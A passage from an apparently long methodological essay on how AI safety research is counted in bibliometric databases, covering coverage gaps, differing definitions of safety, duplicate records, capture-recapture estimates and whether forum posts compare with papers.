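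This gave 9,439 papers on generative AI. Keywords and one of OpenAI's smaller models then reduced these to 1,178 on safety and reliability. (The study's table has a row for "all" generative AI papers that seems to leave out the safety papers, since the two rows add up to 9,439.)

The comparison could therefore include web-only articles, but only for two companies. The numbers in the table cover all generative AI research, and each institution gets credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

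| Institution | Source of documents | Could web-only articles enter? | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company website | Yes | 62 | 8,127 |
| OpenAI | OpenAlex and company website | Yes | 64 | 17,709 |
| Google DeepMind | OpenAlex | No | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | OpenAlex | No | 369 | 11,973 |
| Meta | OpenAlex | No | 64 | 12,584 |
| Six universities | OpenAlex | No | 3,578 | 78,858 |

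Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate the companies' influence because they did not collect papers from Meta's site. They had access to an earlier team's collection from DeepMind's site but did not use it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* came out four days before their cutoff, so it could be in their dataset if they collected Anthropic's articles late enough and followed links to the *Transformer Circuits* site.

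The citation counts come from Google Scholar, collected with software that searched for each title. Google Scholar suits the added documents because it counts citations to web pages that OpenAlex would drop. The search found no citation count for 43 documents.

Title searches can also badly undercount citations to an important paper. In 2022, OpenAI researchers published "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", which described the method behind ChatGPT's predecessor. The paper had about 13,000 citations, but Strauss and colleagues note that their data contain only an earlier version under a different title, with no citations. Including the paper would have raised OpenAI's citation total by nearly three-quarters.

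Anthropic appears in the comparison only because Strauss and colleagues used company websites as well as OpenAlex. They write that OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic. OpenAlex harvests arXiv, where Anthropic's researchers post many papers, so it is more likely that the records did not list Anthropic as the researchers' employer. With its website included, Anthropic had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities.

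Google DeepMind's lead is more secure. It had more citations than the four most cited universities combined, and counting articles from its own website could only add to its total. The universities would need more than 7,000 extra citations to catch up.

The study also shows a steep fall in DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues link this to press reports that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. They did not collect articles from DeepMind's site, so some of the missing research may have appeared there.

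Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, which affects their main conclusion. They found that 4 percent of company papers, compared with 6 percent of university papers, dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. System cards often report tests for some of these problems, and Strauss and colleagues mention that some discuss persuasion. The company figure represents only 67 of 1,527 papers, so adding about 27 system cards that matched the study's keywords would have raised it to the university level. The gap could still be real, because testing a model before release is different from studying its effects on users, but we can't tell from these data.

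Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's current data. Baidu, in tenth place, has 76. Their absence may be roughly right by number of articles, since Strauss and colleagues credit each of the two with fewer than 65 papers on all of generative AI, even with the companies' websites included. But as a ranking of influence, the list would leave out two of the companies whose safety work researchers cite most.

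### Different definitions of AI safety

The counts also differ because their compilers define safety differently. Five of the seven counts include enough information to calculate what share of the papers examined were about safety.

| Count | Papers examined | Period | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles in English | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 from 12 conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 that mix safety and ethics | 2.8%, or 3.4% with the mixed papers |
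| Silva | 69,290 from ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 55,794 from three conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 on generative AI from 11 institutions | 2020–March 2025 | 1,178 | 12% |

Strauss and colleagues report the highest share, partly because they looked only at generative AI and counted research on bias and privacy as safety. ETO also uses a broad definition, but it compares safety research with all AI research, including applications in fields such as medicine.

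Silva tested how much the definition matters by comparing labels for the 4,317 papers that were also in Roytburg and Miller's study. Silva's screening matched 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27 percent of their safety labels. It classified another 31 percent of their safety papers as reliability and 32 percent as general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller count work on robustness and verification as safety, while Silva reserves the term for research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems.

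The two studies' safety totals, 2,874 and 2,182, are fairly close, but the lists behind them differ more than the totals suggest. Of the papers that Silva could match, only about 510 were safety papers on both lists.

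## How incomplete coverage distorts counts

Even when researchers agree on what counts as AI safety research, a database can give them misleading totals because it covers some kinds of document much better than others. Comparisons between labs or years would still be sound if the database missed the same share of documents from each, but that share varies because labs publish in different places and the field's publishing habits change.

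### A formula for the observed count

To predict how many documents a database will show, multiply the true number of each kind by the coverage rate for that kind, then add up the results:

observed count = (arXiv papers × their coverage rate) + (web-only articles × their coverage rate) + the same product for every other kind

Suppose a database holds 95 percent of arXiv papers and 5 percent of web-only articles. These rates are invented, but a catalogue that harvests arXiv and has no regular way to collect web pages could easily have similar ones. Suppose also that two labs each produce 100 documents in a year.

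| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers produced | 40 | 80 |
| Web-only articles produced | 60 | 20 |
| True output | 100 | 100 |
| arXiv papers in the database | 38 | 76 |
| Web-only articles in the database | 3 | 1 |
| Observed count | 41 | 77 |
| Observed share of the two labs' output | 35% | 65% |

Lab B appears to have produced nearly twice as much as Lab A, although their output was equal. If both labs had put 60 documents on arXiv, the database would have shown 59 for each, and the comparison would have been right even though the database missed 41 documents from each lab. Similar publishing habits matter more to a comparison than high coverage does.

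The same problem affects growth. Suppose the field's output doubles while researchers move from arXiv to their own websites.

| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers produced | 70 | 80 |
| Web-only articles produced | 30 | 120 |
| True output | 100 | 200 |
| Observed count | 68 | 82 |

Measured growth is about 21 percent, because the database mostly tracks arXiv, where output barely rose. If the web-only share had reached 70 percent, the observed count would have fallen to 64, and the field would have appeared to shrink while its output doubled. Incomplete coverage can also overstate growth. If output stayed at 100 while the web-only share fell from 60 to 30 percent, perhaps because labs began posting copies on arXiv, the count would rise from 41 to 68.

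Researchers can try to correct these errors by dividing the observed number of each kind of document by its coverage rate. This works for arXiv papers, since 38 divided by 0.95 gives Lab A's actual total of 40, but it works badly for web-only articles. With 5 percent coverage, the database could easily hold anywhere from one to five of Lab A's 60 articles, so the corrected figure could range from 20 to 100. Counting the articles on the lab's own site is more reliable.

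### Records that searches miss

A search can also miss documents that the database holds. Keyword searches usually look at titles and abstracts, and many records have no abstract. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex: Features, Advantages and Limitations*, counted 107.3 million records without one in OpenAlex's core, or 40 percent. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) reports that 45.5 percent of works in the May 2024 version lacked an English abstract.

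This gap affects conventional publications more than preprints. Borrego and Urbano cite research showing that several large publishers, including Elsevier and the engineering society IEEE, deposited no abstracts with Crossref in 2023 and 2024. arXiv requires an abstract, so a keyword search is more likely to find a safety preprint than an IEEE conference paper with no preprint.

A change in how a database handles abstracts can look like a surge in research. *Mapping the global research landscape of ischemia–reperfusion injury in cardiac surgery* (2026) found 7 documents on its subject in Web of Science for 1990 and 27 for 1991, when the database began indexing abstracts systematically.

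Searches for a lab's papers depend on the affiliations a database records. SUB Göttingen checked 13.5 million articles in journals from 25 publishers. OpenAlex's September 2025 snapshot listed an institution for 95 percent of the articles from 2023 but only 61 percent of those from 2025. If a lab published 100 such articles in each year, a search by affiliation would find about 95 and then 61, and the lab's output would appear to fall by about a third. After OpenAlex's Walden rewrite, the shares were 84 percent for 2023 and 54 percent for 2025. The sample excludes conference papers and preprints, so the shares for AI safety papers could be better or worse.

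*Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) also found that missing affiliations were prominent among the papers that only Scopus linked to an institution. However, it reports that OpenAlex has fixed a fault in searches for the affiliations of authors listed after a paper's first 100. This should make it easier to find papers from the largest AI companies, which can have hundreds of authors.

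A database inflates an institution's publication count when it wrongly assigns other institutions' papers to it. Borrego and Urbano describe a 2024 test with the École des Ponts, a French engineering school. OpenAlex retrieved 93 percent of the school's publications, but 24 percent of the documents it returned belonged to other institutions. For a school with 100 publications, those rates imply about 122 results, of which 93 are correct, so the count is too high even though seven of the school's own papers are missing.

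### Growth that comes from the database

Databases add old documents as well as new ones. *The growth of science and database coverage* (Michels and Schmoch, 2012) found that the number of articles in Web of Science grew by 34 percent between 2000 and 2008. According to the breakdown quoted in *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), only 17 percent represented growth in science. The rest came from the database adding journals that already existed.

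*Growth rates of modern science* relies mainly on the references in papers, on the assumption that changes in the database affect them less. This approach could suit AI safety, since papers cite forum posts that databases don't index, but it would need a source that, like Scopus, keeps references it can't match to an indexed document.

Trends can also change between two versions of the same database. In the September 2025 snapshot of OpenAlex that Haupka analysed, the number of journal articles rose 6.7 percent from 2023 to 2024. In the February 2026 snapshot, it rose 8.3 percent. Between the two snapshots, the number of records attached to a conference for publication years 2018 to 2024 fell 42 percent, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million. OpenAlex may have moved many of these to another source type without deleting them, but a researcher who filtered for conferences, where much AI safety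 research appears, would still see the drop.

Small counts are especially unstable. Sterligov (2025) ran the same script on three dates to count TU Munich's 2020 papers in OpenAlex, journal by journal, and shared the results with other OpenAlex users in *changing counts of papers linked to institutions?*. For one journal, the script found 14 papers in June 2025, 3 in the first week of November and 14 again on November 10. Most of the differences Sterligov reported were only one or two papers, but many counts were below ten. The count for an AI safety nonprofit with a dozen indexed papers could vary similarly.

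Researchers can avoid mixing database versions by taking every year's count from one snapshot. This doesn't help if coverage differs between publication years within the snapshot, as it does for affiliations.

### Lost citations

OpenAlex omits citations to documents it has no record of, and also some citations to documents it does have. Borrego and Urbano found an article with nine references whose OpenAlex record listed only five. Three of the four missing references were to U.S. Department of Education documents and one was to a book, and OpenAlex had a record of at least one of the four.

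References from grey literature can disappear too. The most cited OpenAlex record that shows no references is the manual for R, a programming language for statistics, but the manual itself lists nine.

Lost citations can also shorten a list of documents. Many researchers find further papers by following references from ones they already know. In OpenAlex, they cannot reach a forum post this way if the database has no record of the post, however many papers cite it.

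### Duplicate records

Counts are too high when the forum post, preprint and conference version of one work are entered separately. Suppose the field produces 100 works. All 100 appear as forum posts, 50 also as preprints, and 20 of those 50 also as conference papers. A community corpus that collects from all three sources without merging versions would have 170 entries.

A scholarly database that held 95 percent of the preprints and conference papers and 5 percent of the posts would have about 72 records of these works. Merging the duplicates would leave about 51 works. The unmerged total is closer to the true total of 100, but only because duplicates make up for some of the missing posts. A researcher who merges the records may therefore get a less accurate total unless they also add the missing posts.

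Duplicate records also split an article's citations, sometimes with implausible results. Borrego and Urbano found two OpenAlex records for one article in *Nature*, one with 66,550 citations and the other with 3,729. The journal's own site showed 3,473, so adding the two OpenAlex counts would make the error worse.

Merging usually starts with titles. Strauss and colleagues removed duplicate titles and generally kept the peer-reviewed version, but this misses duplicates whose titles changed between versions. Khabsa and Giles (2014), in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, used a more flexible method to match records from two search engines. They split each title into pairs of neighbouring words, divided the number of pairs that two titles shared by the number of distinct pairs across both, and counted a result above 0.50 as a match.

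For example, Turner's title, "Reward is not the optimization target", has five word pairs. If he published a paper called "Reward is not the optimization target of reinforcement learning", it would have the same five pairs and three more, so the two titles would score 5/8, or 0.63, and the method would match them. A reply arguing the opposite, called "Reward is the optimization target", would share three of six pairs and score exactly 0.50. Khabsa and Giles checked the matches by hand and found mistakes in fewer than 2 percent. AI safety titles could produce more mistakes, since posts often answer one another and the instalments of *Circuits Updates* differ mainly in their dates.

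### Estimating the total from two lists

Comparing two incomplete lists gives an estimate of how many documents are on neither. Suppose one list has 300 documents, another has 200, and 60 are on both. The first list then has 30 percent of the documents on the second. If it also has 30 percent of all documents, the total is 300 / 0.3 = 1,000. The two lists together have 440 different documents, so about 560 are on neither.

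Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. The general formula is the size of the first list times the size of the second, divided by the overlap. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four conditions for using it:

- Being on one list does not affect an item's chance of being on the other.
- The researcher can match items between the lists accurately.
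- Every item has the same chance of being on a given list.
- The population does not change between the two lists.

Khabsa and Giles applied the method to scholarly documents in January 2013. They compared the documents citing 150 papers in Google Scholar and in Microsoft's academic search engine. Microsoft's engine had 41.8 percent of the citing documents that Google Scholar had. Dividing its 47.8 million English-language documents by 0.418 gave an estimate of about 114 million on the web. Khabsa and Giles call this a lower bound, because a document in one search engine is more likely than average to be in the other.

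The estimated total is too low if being on one list makes an item more likely to be on the other, because the large overlap makes both lists look nearly complete. It is too high if being on one list makes an item less likely to be on the other, because the small overlap suggests that both lists are missing a great deal. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains this rule for records of deaths at work.

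A list of forum posts and a list of papers would probably overlap less than chance would predict, because Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tends to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv. The next table shows the effect with invented numbers for a field of 1,000 works, half of them theoretical. Within each half, the lists overlap as much as chance would predict.

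| | True number | On the forum list | On the paper list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical works | 500 | 250 | 20 | 10 |
| Applied works | 500 | 50 | 180 | 18 |
| All works | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 28 |

The formula gives 300 × 200 / 28, or about 2,140 works, more than twice the true number of 1,000. Estimating the two halves separately correctly gives 250 × 20 / 10 = 500 and 50 × 180 / 18 = 500. With real data, the overlap would probably still be too small within each half, because many authors who post an idea on a forum never write it up as a paper, whatever its subject.

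Poor matching raises the estimate further. If a researcher comparing the original lists of 300 and 200 missed 20 of the 60 shared items because the titles had changed, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. The estimate would also be too high if one list stopped in 2020 and the other ran to 2025, because they would overlap too little.

Other errors lower the estimate. Well-known works are more likely to be on every list, and several community corpora borrowed from earlier ones. Two lists alone aren't enough to tell which errors are larger. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because testing whether two lists are independent requires a third.

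This method is most useful for reports scattered across the websites of many small organisations, where no complete list exists. Even there, researchers should present the result as a rough estimate and say whether they expect it to be too high or too low. The method is unnecessary for forum posts, since a forum's own archive should list all of its public posts.

### Whether posts and papers are comparable

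Correcting for coverage makes sense only if a missing post matters as much as a missing paper, and the main objection to counting posts is that it often doesn't. A conference paper may report a year of experiments, while a post may record an afternoon's thoughts or be the fourth part of a series. Adding them together would reward people for publishing in small pieces and make the field seem to grow whenever its members posted more often.

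In Kirchner and colleagues' data, the five most prolific authors in the alignment foundations group, which is mostly forum posts, wrote up to 444 of its 988 documents, or 45 percent. Stuart Armstrong alone wrote 154. In the tool alignment group, which is mostly arXiv papers, the top five wrote at most 75 of 593, or 13 percent. Both top-five totals are upper limits because a document with several authors may count more than once. Counting documents would therefore let a few frequent posters greatly affect the measured size of the theoretical side of the field.

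If the objection holds, the misleading result for the two labs could even be about right. If each web-only article represented a sixth as much research as an arXiv paper, Lab A would have produced the equivalent of 50 papers and Lab B about 83. Lab A's share would then be 38 percent, close to the 35 percent in the database.

Leaving posts out of a count still implies a comparison with papers. With coverage rates of 95 percent for arXiv papers and 5 percent for web-only articles, the database in effect gives an article one nineteenth the weight of a paper. Nobody chose that weight, and it applies equally to a short announcement and to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which represents far more work than many conference papers.

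The simplest response to the objection is to report each kind of document separately. In the growth example, readers would see that arXiv papers rose from 70 to 80 and web-only articles from 30 to 120, and could interpret those changes themselves. Separate counts don't give a single total, but a total would depend on how many posts equal a paper, which nobody has measured. Researchers would still need a rule for works that exist in several forms, such as counting each one under its most formal version.

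A quality threshold could exclude the least substantial posts. A commenter on the LessWrong post *publish or perish*, who had come from neuroscience, argued that public comments do the job of peer review faster, and that tags could separate long, rigorous work from quick write-ups. Tags would be a convenient filter if authors and moderators applied them consistently. But not every post attracts careful comments, and a forum's votes partly measure popularity. Hendrycks's threshold of 300 hours' work comes closer to measuring substance, but readers can't see how long a post took.

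Any threshold applied to posts should apply equally to papers. For work up to 2024, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) accepted papers from top venues regardless of citations but required other papers to have 20. It acknowledges that this rule favours formal venues over industry work in preprints and blog posts. Sorting a random sample of both posts and papers by whether they contain a new result or argument would be fairer, though slower.

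Weighting by length is easy because software can count words, and it would stop ten short posts from outweighing one long paper. But it also gives wordy texts more weight, and forums, unlike conferences, don't limit length. Weighting by citations is worse for this purpose, since most databases drop or set aside citations to posts. Posts would get almost no weight because of the same gap the researcher was trying to correct.

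Separate counts are the best default, with a second version that applies a quality threshold for anyone who needs a shorter list. Length and citations help describe the documents in a count, but shouldn't decide how much each one contributes.

### Steps for a defensible count

1. Write down what counts as AI safety research, which kinds of document to include and which dates to cover, before choosing a database.
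2. Collect each kind from the place that lists it most completely. This means arXiv or the proceedings for papers, the forum's own archive for posts, and the organisations' websites for articles and reports.
3. Group copies into works, using DOIs and arXiv numbers first and titles second. Check a sample of the matches by hand. Date each work by its first public version, or state a different rule and keep to it.
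4. If a database supplies any of the counts, measure its coverage rate for each kind by looking up random titles. Then check how many of the titles it holds also appear in the search used for the count.
5. Have two people label a random sample of the documents as safety research or not, and report how often they agree. If software did the sorting, compare its labels with theirs.
6. Give each kind its own row. When comparing institutions, state how joint papers count. Splitting the credit raised the companies' part of Strauss and colleagues' safety papers from 33 to 37 percent.
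7. Take all years from one snapshot, and report its date, the search terms and, for OpenAlex, whether the count covers the core or both corpora. For a trend, repeat the count using only outlets that the database covered throughout the period.
8. Test whether the conclusion depends on how much a web-only document counts. In the example of the two labs, Lab A's share is 33 percent if web-only articles count for nothing and 50 percent if they count as much as papers. The claim that Lab B puts more papers on arXiv is true either way. The claim that it does more research is true only if a web-only article represents less research than a paper.
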